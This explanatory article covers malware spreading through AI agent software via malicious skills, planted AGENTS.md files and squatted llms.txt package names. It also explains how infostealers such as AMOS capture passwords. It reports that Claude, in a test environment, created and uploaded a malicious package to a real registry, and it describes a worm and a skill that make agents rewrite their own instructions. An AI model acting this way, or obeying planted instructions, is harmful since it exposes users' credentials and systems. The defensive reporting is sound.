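# How malware spreads through AI agent software and captures the credentials users enter

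## How AI agent software works and where credentials enter it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. People use agents to write code, answer email and do routine computer tasks. This work requires access to files and accounts, so users give their agents passwords, keys and other credentials. Malware can reach an agent through an add-on, a configuration file or a message, collect those credentials, and sometimes copy itself to other projects, machines and agents.

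A language model by itself only produces text. An agent framework is the program around the model that loads instructions, runs tools and keeps state. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a framework used mostly for programming. OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram, Signal and Discord. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-copying attacks on agents, cites project telemetry from April 2026 showing more than 40,000 active OpenClaw instances.

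### One task, from request to command

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a project. Before the model reads the request, the framework adds CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, and text from a memory file of notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the framework loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory file, whichever comes first. Files like these are workspace files, which hold instructions or memory that an agent loads into its context window. The context window is all the text the model reads before it chooses its next action.

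OpenClaw has a longer set of files. According to its *Agent runtime* page, on the first turn of a new session the framework inserts AGENTS.md (operating instructions), SOUL.md (persona and boundaries), USER.md (a profile of the owner) and a few others into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation.

The model now reads the context window and produces a tool request, in this case for the command that runs the test suite. The framework executes the command and adds the output to the context window. The model reads the error messages and requests a search of the source files, then reads the relevant ones, edits them and runs the tests again. Anthropic describes chains of dozens of such actions. Each step adds more text to the window. Much of it, such as a library's source code, a web page or the output of somebody else's program, comes from people other than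 the user.

Each command runs under the user's account, with that account's access to files and the network. Anthropic describes what Claude Code can do in the terminal as "Any command you could run". The user chooses how strictly the framework checks these actions. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky.

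OpenClaw can run tools in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, but the owner has to turn it on. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* page states that everything runs on the host when sandboxing is off. The agent's workspace folder does not confine the agent either. OpenClaw describes the folder as a default working directory and "not a hard sandbox". In the March 2026 version that Zhang and colleagues examined, the default configuration ran tool calls based only on the model's reasoning, with no second authorization.

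OpenClaw's developers describe its default settings as conservative, and the settings do limit who can talk to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the Gateway (the long-running process that connects chat channels to the agent) accepts connections only from the same machine on an ordinary installation. Most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and group chats need an allowlist. These defaults offer much less protection against a malicious web page that the agent reads at its owner's request, or a malicious add-on that the owner installs.

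Zhang and colleagues divide this kind of framework into the model, the tool layer, the configuration and saved state, and the "personality and guardrails". In OpenClaw, the personality and guardrails are largely in SOUL.md, so many of the limits on the agent's behaviour are sentences in a file. The model tends to give workspace files the most authority, skills less and memory the least, but according to their analysis, the software does not enforce that ranking.

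### Text for the model, code for the machine

Users extend agents with parts that other people wrote. Some are text that has no effect until a model interprets it, and others are programs that run without the model checking them first.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that adds an ability to an agent. In OpenClaw, it is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The framework lists the names and descriptions of the available skills in the system prompt, and the model opens the full instructions when a task requires them. A skill for summarizing documents might specify which program to run and with which options.

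A skill's text cannot run anything, but a model with a shell can carry out whatever the text describes, so the instructions can act much like code. OpenClaw's *Skills* page advises users to "Treat third-party skills as untrusted code" and to read them before enabling them. A skill's author can also bypass the model, either by specifying programs for the framework to download and install or by connecting a typed command directly to a tool.

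An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A server might search a company's issue tracker or query a database. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, a server can be a remote service or a process on the user's machine. The framework starts a local server as a subprocess, often with the same privileges as the framework. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol do not count an attack by a local server as a flaw in their software, since a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Tool descriptions and results also enter the model's context window, so even a remote server, which runs no code on the user's machine, supplies text to the model.

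A hook is a command that an agent framework runs automatically when a specific event occurs. Claude Code can run hooks when a session starts, when the user submits a prompt, and before or after each tool call. Developers use them for tasks such as running tests after every edit or blocking a dangerous deletion. The model does not choose whether an ordinary command hook runs, and Anthropic warns that such hooks execute "with your full user permissions".

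A project's settings file can contain hooks, so a downloaded project can come with commands attached. In an interactive session, Claude Code doesn't run them until the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder. When a script starts Claude Code without a person present, no dialog appears and Claude Code treats the folder as trusted. OpenClaw also has hooks, which run inside the Gateway once the owner has enabled them. Its plugins are larger extensions whose code runs in the Gateway's process, and installing or updating one is enough to run code, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* page.

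Most of these parts come from a registry, a public site from which users install skills, MCP servers or code packages. OpenClaw's registry for skills is ClawHub. Agents also install from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which programmers have long used. A single command, typed by the user or generated by the model, is usually enough to install a part written by a stranger.

### Terms from computer security

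Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. It works because everything in the context window influences the model's output, regardless of source. A web page can contain an instruction addressed to any agent that reads it, and an agent that follows it acts with its user's permissions.

An infostealer is malware that collects passwords, keys, cookies and files and sends them to an attacker. It can do this in a single run, so removing it afterwards does not undo the theft.

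A worm is malware that copies itself to new systems without the attacker directing each step. Among agents, a worm may be ordinary code or written instructions that one agent passes to the next.

A program's software supply chain is everything it depends on that other people wrote, and the sites and accounts that deliver that material. An attacker who alters one widely used package reaches everyone who installs it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers ClawHub a critical link in this chain because skills have broad access to the local system.

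### Where users enter credentials

A user-entered credential is a password, key or code that a person types or pastes into a dialog, form, chat or configuration file. The operating system displays a dialog for the computer's login password when a program tries to make a protected change or open the store of saved passwords. People sign in to websites through browser forms, including on the pages where they approve an agent's access to their mail or calendar.

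Chat is a newer place for users to enter credentials. When an agent reports that it lacks a key, the user may paste the key into the conversation. The key then enters the context window and is usually saved to a file too. Claude Code writes every message and tool result to a plaintext transcript. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* page warns that session transcripts can include pasted secrets, although the software tries to redact them.

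Agent software usually keeps the keys it needs repeatedly in configuration files. OpenClaw lets the owner enter an API key for each skill, either as plain text or as a reference to a secret stored elsewhere. When a run starts, OpenClaw copies the key into its own process environment, where the programs that the skill uses can read it. It restores the old environment when the run ends.

MCP servers can also ask the user for information in the middle of a task. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a server must not request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials through a form in the agent's interface. It must send the user to a web address instead, which keeps the credentials out of the model's context. A malicious server can ignore this rule and use a form anyway, and sending the user to a web page does not protect the credentials if the attacker runs that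 page. In Claude Code, a hook can also read or change what the user typed into such a form before the server receives it.

What a thief gains depends on the kind of credential.

| Credential | Ordinary use | What a thief can do with it | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A person types it to sign in | Sign in as the owner, unless a second factor blocks the attempt, and try the same password on other sites. A computer's login password can also unlock saved passwords on that machine. | The owner changes it |
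| API key | A program sends it with each request to a service | Use the service at the owner's expense and read the data that the key covers, usually with no second factor | The owner revokes it |
| Session cookie | A browser sends it so that a site recognizes a user who has signed in | Load it into another browser and continue the session, often without the password or second factor | The session expires, or the site cancels it |
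| Token | An application sends it to act in an account without the password | Do whatever the token permits, such as read mail, change code, publish a package or post as a bot | The token expires, or the owner revokes it |

The categories overlap, since an API key is in effect a long-lived token. Some services also issue a refresh token, which an application exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. A thief with a refresh token can keep getting in long after the first access token stops working. Changing a password does not always cancel cookies and tokens already issued, so a victim who changes only the password may leave the thief signed in.

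### From entry to spread

An attack that uses all of this has five steps.

1. **Entry.** The attacker's text or code reaches the agent in a skill, a package, an MCP server, a workspace file, a web page or a message.
2. **Execution.** The code runs directly, as a hook or a local server does, or the model follows the text and calls a tool.
3. **Capture.** The malware records a credential as the user types it, or finds one that the user entered earlier.
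4. **Reuse.** The attacker, or the malware itself, uses the credential to get into an account or service.
5. **Spread.** The malicious text or code reaches another project, machine or agent, and the sequence starts again there.

Many attacks steal credentials without spreading. An infostealer hidden in a skill can upload a user's saved passwords once and never copy itself anywhere. The attacker may sell the passwords or empty an account without infecting the victim's colleagues or their agents. Stolen credentials let malware spread when they give write access to something other people install or open. For example, malware can use a stolen package-publishing token to release an infected version of a package under the victim's name.

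Malware can also spread without stealing credentials. The worm that Zhang and colleagues built for a closed test network gets an OpenClaw agent to write the worm's text into the agent's AGENTS.md file, which the framework loads at every new session. The agent then passes the text to other agents in shared chat channels. The worm needs no stolen password to do this because the agent already has permission to post. One of the three payloads that the researchers attached only used up processor time, memory and paid model usage. Another collected details of the host, including its environment variables, where many programs keep their API keys.

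## How malicious code gets into agent software

The simplest way to get malicious code into a person's agent is to publish an add-on that the person will choose to install. ClawHub made that easy in early 2026, when it was open to anyone by default (The Hacker News, 2026). According to the software-security company Snyk (2026), a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. Nobody reviewed the upload, and publishers did not have to sign their code. Snyk measured fewer than 50 new skills a day in mid-January and more than 500 a day by early February.

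### Skills published as malware

In early February, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi wrote the report in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that worked on the audit with the researcher Oren Yomtov, who checked every finding.

A ClawHavoc skill had professional-looking documentation and an ordinary purpose, such as summarizing YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program that the skill supposedly needed to work, but the helper was the malware. Windows users got a link to a ZIP archive and a password to open it. Locking the archive prevented antivirus scanners from inspecting its contents. Mac users got a link to a text-sharing site, with instructions to copy a script from there into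 the Terminal.

The Mac script displayed the address of a supposed installer as a decoy and decoded a scrambled line of text into a command that fetched a second script from the attackers' server. The second script downloaded a program into a temporary folder, removed the attributes that macOS uses to restrict downloaded files, and ran the program. Koi matched the program to Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), an infostealer that criminals can rent over Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. AMOS takes saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and it can get the Mac's login password through a fake password dialog. The Windows program could record keystrokes.

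Either a person or an agent could carry out the installation. A researcher known as 6mile, quoted by The Hacker News, described skills that persuaded users to run the commands. Unit 42 describes the false prerequisite as an instruction to the agent, which can decode and run a command without anyone opening a terminal. Koi's report does not distinguish between the two cases. The skill on ClawHub contained only directions to the malware, so the attackers could replace the script on the text-sharing site without editing the skill.

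Cryptocurrency tools were the largest group in Koi's list, with 111 skills, followed by YouTube utilities with 57. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch users who mistyped it, and the attackers presented 28 as automatic updaters. Unit 42 found that updater skills also scheduled a recurring job on the machine, so the connection to the attackers continued after the user removed the skill. Many listings were copies of one another with a few random characters added to the name. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, an analysis from the same week, linked one account to 199 skills.

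Some of the six skills outside the main campaign would have been hard for even a careful reader to spot. Three used much the same trick as the campaign, a fake authentication tool that the user had to download. But two prediction-market skills had no suspicious installation step. Their code did search markets, but around line 180 the author had inserted a command that gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. The sixth, presented as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys and sent the contents to a web address. Bitdefender found a similarly inconspicuous skill that its author described as a backup utility. It kept scanning the OpenClaw workspace for private key files and uploaded any it could read.

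Koi kept scanning ClawHub and by February 16 had found 824 malicious skills. The registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then. The new disguises included fake security scanners.

### Clean copies that turn malicious

A skill can also become malicious after people have checked it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign of this kind on skills.sh, a registry that the web-hosting company Vercel runs. The listings linked to files in a GitHub repository, and the repository's owner could change those files after users trusted the listings.

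On July 2 the attacker copied the entire public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organization with almost the same name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by July 5, still identical to the genuine ones. One already displayed 2,264 installs, and Zenity Labs does not explain how a three-day-old copy had so many. On July 11 the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places in its copy of the repository, and the leading copied skill was eighth on the skills.sh trending list that day. Zenity Labs noticed the copied skills late on August 1, by which time their combined install count had passed 1.7 million. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing about them.

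Authors of skills can split the instructions into several files, which the agent opens only as needed, and the attacker used this feature to hide the setup guide. The main Paperclip files described legitimate work, so a person who read only the first file of the skill would have seen nothing wrong. Several of these files referred the agent to a second skill, which referred it to the setup guide if Paperclip was not yet installed. In the guide, the attacker described the malicious copy as the only supported version and warned against the genuine package. An agent that followed the guide downloaded code from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. The code was an infostealer that searched for developers' keys and tokens.

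The same attacker also put infostealers into two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Outside researchers reported the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the malicious skills lasted about three weeks. One likely reason is that companies and volunteers have watched PyPI for years with tools that look for malicious code, whereas the skills contained a page of installation advice.

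In a statement released with the research, Zenity (2026) described dozens of other malicious skills. More than 30% of the dangerous ones used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run malware. One led the agent to edit its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if the owner deleted it. Another replaced Claude users' tool for creating skills without notifying the user. A third was installed more than 250,000 times over several months and reached the registry's top 150 before anyone detected it. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security software for agents and launched a scanner with this research. The quick removals by Vercel and GitHub give some independent support to Zenity's account of the Paperclip copies.

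### Instructions that agents find for themselves

An attacker may not need the user to install anything, because agents read a lot of text during ordinary work. A downloaded code project contains many files that can affect an agent. Google Cloud groups these files by whether they execute, instruct, connect or extend. AGENTS.md is the standard example of a file that instructs, and a coding agent loads it from the folder where a session starts.

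Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a malicious AGENTS.md file found in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. The company's monitoring software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package, and the researchers traced the instruction to install it to that file. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (VPNLab.io, 2026), the file was 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, its author presented the malicious package as a tool the agent should set up before starting the user's task.

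Forever Security's explanation depends on the fact that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. The page's author chooses the file's name and contents. Operating systems block a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they do not apply that check to a text file, even one that an agent will read as instructions when it starts in that folder.

When the researchers tested the whole chain, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code did so in about half, according to rulestack, in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. Claude Code used to look only for its own CLAUDE.md. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, it has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md since September 2026, so one planted file can now work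 against both agents.

The figures on how common this exposure is come from Forever Security's own customers. About half of them had someone running a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and about a quarter of agent sessions opened a real browser. Nobody outside the company, which sells monitoring for agents, has checked these figures. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, stresses that Forever Security could not determine how the file in the real case reached the customer's machine. The tests prove that a website could have put it there, but someone could also have downloaded it inside an archive or copied it from a project.

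The harm a planted file can do depends heavily on the agent's approval settings. Backslash Security describes an interactive mode of Codex, in which the user must approve every shell command, and an unattended mode, in which commands run without approval. An attack through a planted file can therefore succeed in unattended mode if the model follows the file's instructions, while in interactive mode the user would also have to approve the resulting commands.

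Even legitimate documentation can lead an agent to malware. Many websites publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. Software companies often use it to direct agents to installation instructions. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports on a study in which researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 such files. On 120 sites, or about 2% of the domains, the file named a code package or domain that nobody had registered. Anyone could have registered those names and used them to distribute malware.

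The researchers claimed a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes this from prompt injection, where somebody plants a malicious instruction on purpose. Here a real company wrote the instruction in good faith, so a filter that looks for hostile wording would find nothing. The instruction became dangerous later, when someone else could take over the name.

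Some skills refer to packages that never existed. The security company Aikido tracked one such name, react-codeshift, which a language model had apparently made up by combining the names of two real packages. The name first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written skills that someone uploaded to GitHub together. By the time an Aikido researcher registered it to prevent misuse, the reference had spread to 237 repositories, mostly through copying. The empty package then drew a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the skills. Aikido calls the spread viral but shallow because no major project was involved.

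Download counts for a newly claimed package name can be misleading because security companies automatically install new packages to inspect them. Sophos describes an incident in which Claude, working in a test environment, found a document that recommended a Python package missing from PyPI. Claude created a malicious package under that name and uploaded it to the real registry. The package was online for about an hour and reached 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The llms.txt study is more convincing than a download count alone because its packages recorded which programs triggered each installation. The risk also depends on how many agents read llms.txt files. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, in which 97% of llms.txt files received no requests.

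### How registries screen skills, and what got through

Other add-ons besides skills have this problem too (the MCP Registry has listed an infected repository), but screening is best documented for ClawHub. ClawHub's screening was minimal at first. In February 2026 it added a way for users to report a suspicious skill. It then arranged for VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, to scan uploads. VirusTotal had already detected hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days, according to its *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

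According to longform.social, ClawHub's new system blocks downloads of skills that the scan rates as malicious, warns about suspicious ones and rescans every active skill daily. ClawHub also started using ClawScan, which analyses a skill's code. The daily rescan is a sensible defence against authors who publish a clean skill and edit it later, but it does not help if the skill stays the same and the author changes a file on another server.

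Unit 42 examined the skills remaining on ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious ones that users could still download. Two of them, which appeared on May 17, claimed to help with using the charting service TradingView on a Mac. They contained the same false prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, with a link to a text-sharing site and a scrambled command, but used a new server and infostealer. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. This failure is hard to excuse because Koi had described the pattern in detail more than three months earlier.

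A skill called omnicogg evaded scanners because of its size. Its README file began with a command to download AMOS, followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, so they did not read the command. The software company JFrog disclosed the skill in March. In mid-May it was still available, and VirusTotal rated it clean.

The other two skills did not need malware. The money-radar skill offered advice on banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any question, and to use the referral links in the list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time. The letssendit skill directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. The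 operator could buy first at the lowest price, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Antivirus engines look for code that resembles known malware, and a written instruction to recommend certain links does not resemble it.

OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. On June 1, ClawHub announced that it would also work with NVIDIA, which provides documentation of what each skill does and an analysis tool to run on every skill. Unit 42 does not give the number of skills it examined, so its five cases show particular gaps in the screening but can't be used to estimate how many malicious skills passed overall.

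Scanners built for skills may do better than general antivirus engines. Snyk's scanner combines fixed rules with language models that read the instructions. Snyk reports that its detectors for critical flaws caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. The detection rate is probably too high, because Snyk confirmed its malicious samples by reviewing skills in a study that relied on the same scanner, so a skill that the scanner missed had little chance of getting into the test. Snyk also found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetched and followed content from elsewhere when they ran. Reviewers cannot fully assess such skills by reading the published files.

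Zenity's scanner runs each skill with a live agent in a sandbox containing fake credentials, and records the files the agent opens and the sites it contacts. This can catch a skill that downloads its malicious part later, as long as the test makes the agent take the harmful step. In the Paperclip copies, for example, the agent opened the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip.

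### What the counts measure

Several security companies have published figures for malicious skills, and news reports often quote them together. ESET, an antivirus company, examined the most skills. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories for its threat report on the first half of 2026.

| Source | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
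|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Every skill on ClawHub at the start of February 2026 | Skills judged malicious, after a person checked each one | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills analysed in the first week of February 2026 | Skills with malicious behaviour | About 17% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, as of February 5, 2026 | Skills with any security flaw | 1,467 (36.82%) |
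| Snyk | The same skills | Malicious payloads that a person confirmed | 76 |
| ESET, as Palmer reports | 900,000 skills in public repositories | Skills blocked as malicious | A rise from about 600 to over 3,000 in the half-year |
| Zenity Labs | One family of look-alike skills on skills.sh, up to August 2, 2026 | Installs shown on the registry's counters | More than 1.7 million |

Koi's figure of 11.9% is the easiest to interpret because it covers a whole registry at one moment. But 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found apparently came from one campaign that published the same thing under many names. The figure therefore mostly reflects how fast one group could upload copies, and it could have doubled or halved in a week without any change in the number of attackers.

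Bitdefender's 17% comes from the same few days and much the same malware, but the company doesn't say how many skills it is a percentage of. A separate Bitdefender advisory puts the number of malicious skills at almost 900. *ClawHavoc*, by antivirus researchers at the Chinese company Antiy, counts at least 1,184 and mentions that ClawHub held 3,498 skills after a large removal. Dividing the first number by the second would not give the malicious share, because the removal had already taken many malicious skills out of the total.

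Snyk's 36.82% is the easiest figure to misread. It includes skills whose authors accidentally left a key in the text and skills that read web pages, which Snyk counts as a flaw because a page might contain a prompt injection. Skills that read web pages make up 17.7% of those on ClawHub, and reading pages is often their purpose. Snyk makes misreading more likely with a headline that includes "Prompt Injection in 36%" and "1467 Malicious Payloads". In the body of the report, 1,467 is the number of skills with any flaw, and the prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of skills on ClawHub.

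The 76 confirmed payloads are a minimum, because Snyk's staff reviewed only hundreds of the 3,984 skills by hand. This partly explains why Snyk's number is so far below Koi's 341 for the same week. Snyk counts 534 skills (13.4%) as having at least one critical flaw, including the confirmed malicious ones. That share looks close to Koi's, but Snyk can count a download from an unfamiliar source as a critical flaw without proof that the download is harmful.

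ESET reports that it blocked roughly 0.3% of the 900,000 skills it examined because they were malicious. This low share does not contradict Koi's findings, because ESET searched far beyond ClawHub and most of the skills it examined were never part of a campaign like ClawHavoc. The fivefold rise could be due to more attackers, rapid growth in the number of skills, or an improvement in ESET's detection.

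Zenity Labs' figure of 1.7 million is the sum of install counters across a family of skills, so one user who installed six skills added six to the total. Several of the skills each showed close to 300,000 installs, as one would expect if people usually installed them as a set. Some installs date from before July 11, when the skills were still clean. Later installs did harm only if an agent opened the setup guide and followed it, or the user ran the malicious copy of Paperclip. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* puts "victims" and "1.7 million downloads" side by side, but Zenity Labs says it does not know how many unique victims there were.

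## How malware captures credentials as users type them

Malware that starts inside an agent session runs with the user's permissions, so it can immediately copy most of the user's files, but some of the most valuable ones are useless without a password. macOS stores saved passwords, keys and certificates in an encrypted keychain, which the login password normally unlocks. Chrome keeps the key to its own saved passwords in the keychain. An attacker who has copied these files still needs the login password, and the easiest way to get it is to trick the user into typing it.

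### A false system dialog

AMOS, the rented infostealer behind the ClawHavoc skills, captures the login password with a fake dialog. TrendAI's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Used to Distribute Atomic macOS Stealer* traces one version of it from the skill to the user's keychain. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, found 39 skills that required a fake OpenClaw command-line tool. The installation instructions were on a separate website, and VirusTotal had rated the skill itself harmless.

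In TrendAI's tests from early 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the trick and stopped the installation, while one running GPT-4o either installed the tool silently or kept telling the user to install a "driver" by hand. TrendAI gives no success rates. GPT-4o was about a year and a half older, so the difference may reflect the models' age more than who made them. Newer models have since replaced both, but Forever Security's October 2026 tests with a planted AGENTS.md file showed that the problem remains.

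Once AMOS is running, it displays a dialog that looks like a request from macOS. The security company Field Effect decoded the script for one version, in which the window has the title "macOS", a warning icon, a field that hides the typed characters and a single OK button. Its text begins "macOS wants to make changes" and includes the user's account name. AMOS checks the typed password with a tool built into macOS. If the password is wrong, the dialog reappears with an error message until the user types the right one. Entering a wrong password on purpose, as some people do to test a suspicious login page, would therefore not expose the dialog as fake.

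AMOS needs no special access to do this, because any program running in the user's account can open a window and give it any title. TrendAI also observed a genuine macOS prompt asking for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. OpenClaw users may have already granted that permission, in which case they would see one fewer warning.

AMOS can use the password to unlock the keychain and run commands as an administrator. Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* describes a case in which the malware saved the verified password in a hidden file and used it to start a second program with higher privileges. The version TrendAI analysed also took documents, KeePass password databases, and data from 19 browsers and 150 cryptocurrency wallets.

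AMOS is common well beyond agent software. According to Sophos, it accounted for almost 40% of the company's macOS protection updates in 2025 and almost half of the Mac infostealer reports from its customers over three months in 2026. Both figures include infections from pirated software and fake help pages, so they do not measure how often AMOS arrives through an agent.

Sophos recommends removing administrator rights from everyday accounts. That would stop AMOS from making system-wide changes with the captured password, but the password would still open the user's keychain. Preventing the program from starting is more effective. In TrendAI's analysis, the macOS security check rejected the AMOS file because it lacked a valid developer signature, but the ClawHavoc script avoids that check by removing the restrictions on the downloaded file.

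Users can also ask themselves whether they just did something that would need a password. This check works less well with an agent, which may install several tools during a task while the user is doing something else.

### The AMOS infection through Cursor

On April 23, 2026, Field Effect detected an AMOS malware attack on a customer's Mac. A Claude Code agent session in the code editor Cursor had downloaded and executed the malware, running all the malicious commands itself.

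The first script checked for a virtual machine, which could indicate a security laboratory, and would have stopped if it had found one. The second script displayed the password dialog and collected the data. It compressed the stolen files, split the archive into 25-megabyte pieces and uploaded them. Less than two minutes passed between the first download and the upload, so a user who became suspicious after typing the password would have had almost no time to react.

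AMOS then installed a second program, with a name resembling part of macOS, that would keep running after the theft. The installation required administrator rights, which the malware got by supplying the user's login password. Field Effect thinks this password probably came from the dialog.

It is less certain how the attack began. The download came from a domain that researchers had previously linked to fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code. Field Effect infers that the attackers tricked the developer into giving the agent the harmful instruction. If so, the developer may simply have pasted bad advice into the chat, and the attack didn't need a malicious skill or hidden prompt injection.

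Using an agent also made the attack harder to spot. Coding agents often download scripts and read many files in quick succession, and this one continued its ordinary work while AMOS was running. Commands that downloaded and ran a file from an untrusted source alerted Field Effect, which recommends auditing such commands even when a company cannot review everything an agent does.

### Counterfeit installers and extensions

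Users may also encounter the malware before they install an agent. *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026) describes an npm package that posed as an OpenClaw installer. The package contained harmless code as a decoy, and its installation script put a malicious program named "openclaw" on the machine. Digital Watch's *Malicious npm package targets developers with Openclaw impersonation* reports about 178 downloads, some of which may have come from automated scanners.

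When the victim ran the program, it displayed progress bars and realistic log messages in the terminal, then a prompt for the computer's password. The stated reason was that OpenClaw had to store credentials in the keychain, which is plausible for an agent. The program allowed five attempts and checked each one against the operating system, with separate methods for macOS, Windows and Linux. It downloaded the second part of the malware in the background.

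On a Mac, the program might then display a second dialog, this time with a false request to give the terminal Full Disk Access. It had instructions and a button that opened the right page of the system settings. If the user granted access, the malware could read Apple Notes, message history and mail account settings, which macOS otherwise protects from programs running in the user's account.

The pretext is plausible for agent software because real agents need broad access. A user who has just decided to let an assistant read their email may not be surprised when it asks for disk access. Palas advises developers to distrust any npm package that requests system credentials. Installing OpenClaw from its official source would have avoided the attack.

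Another counterfeit, Codo AI, was an extension for the code editor VS Code that worked as advertised, letting programmers chat with ChatGPT or DeepSeek. According to Koi, it also downloaded an infostealer that took a screenshot and stole the clipboard's contents, browser sessions and saved Wi-Fi passwords. The attackers bundled their code with an authentic copy of the screenshot program Lightshot, so Windows would start a correctly signed program, which then loaded the malicious file beside it.

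Codo AI had 25 installs when Microsoft removed it on December 8, 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). Both it and the fake OpenClaw installer were real malware on public registries, but their known install counts are small.

### Recording keystrokes, the clipboard and the screen

A fake dialog captures one password, but malware that stays on the machine can capture others as the user enters them. ClawHavoc's Windows program could record keystrokes. In *GlassWorm Hides a RAT Inside a Malicious Chrome Extension*, Makari describes a more elaborate recorder in GlassWorm, malware that reaches developers through code packages and editor extensions. Malwarebytes' *GlassWorm attack installs fake browser extension for surveillance* (2026) covers the same campaign.

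After the initial infection, GlassWorm forces Chrome to install an extension that looks like Google Docs Offline. The user sees a familiar name in the list of extensions and nothing unusual on the page. When the attacker turns on recording, the extension captures typed values on every website, along with details of the form, and sends them every five seconds. It also detects changes to a field, so it can capture pasted passwords.

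On recent versions of macOS, an ordinary keystroke recorder needs the user's permission to record what they type in other applications. A browser extension does not need that permission because it receives the typed text from the page itself. The GlassWorm extension can also take screenshots of a tab and read the clipboard when the attacker sends the command.

Reading the clipboard is an especially effective way to steal credentials from people who run agents. Because an API key is a long random string, most people copy it from the provider's website and paste it into a configuration file or the agent's chat. The malware in the counterfeit OpenClaw installer read the clipboard every three seconds and looked for text in the format of an OpenAI, Amazon Web Services or Stripe key. It sent any match to the attacker immediately, so deleting the key from the chat a moment later did not protect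 it.

A screenshot can capture a new API key, a recovery code or private messages. Websites usually hide a password as the user types it, but they may display a new API key in full so that the user can copy it.

GlassWorm can combine monitoring with a fake window. On Windows machines that have the Ledger Live wallet application, it installs a program that waits for the owner to plug in a Ledger or Trezor, devices that store cryptocurrency keys offline. The program then displays a fake error and 24 fields for the recovery phrase, the words that restore a wallet on a new device. It shuts down the real Ledger application and reopens its own window if the victim closes it. The device protects its keys from malware on the computer, but not if the owner types the recovery phrase there.

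These recorders appear in real attacks, and the agent's approval prompts cannot stop them once they are running. An employer can configure browsers to accept only approved extensions, though a program with administrator rights may be able to change that setting. A password manager can fill in passwords automatically without passing them through the keyboard or the clipboard, but an extension on the same page may still be able to read them.

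### Requests in the agent's chat or in a form

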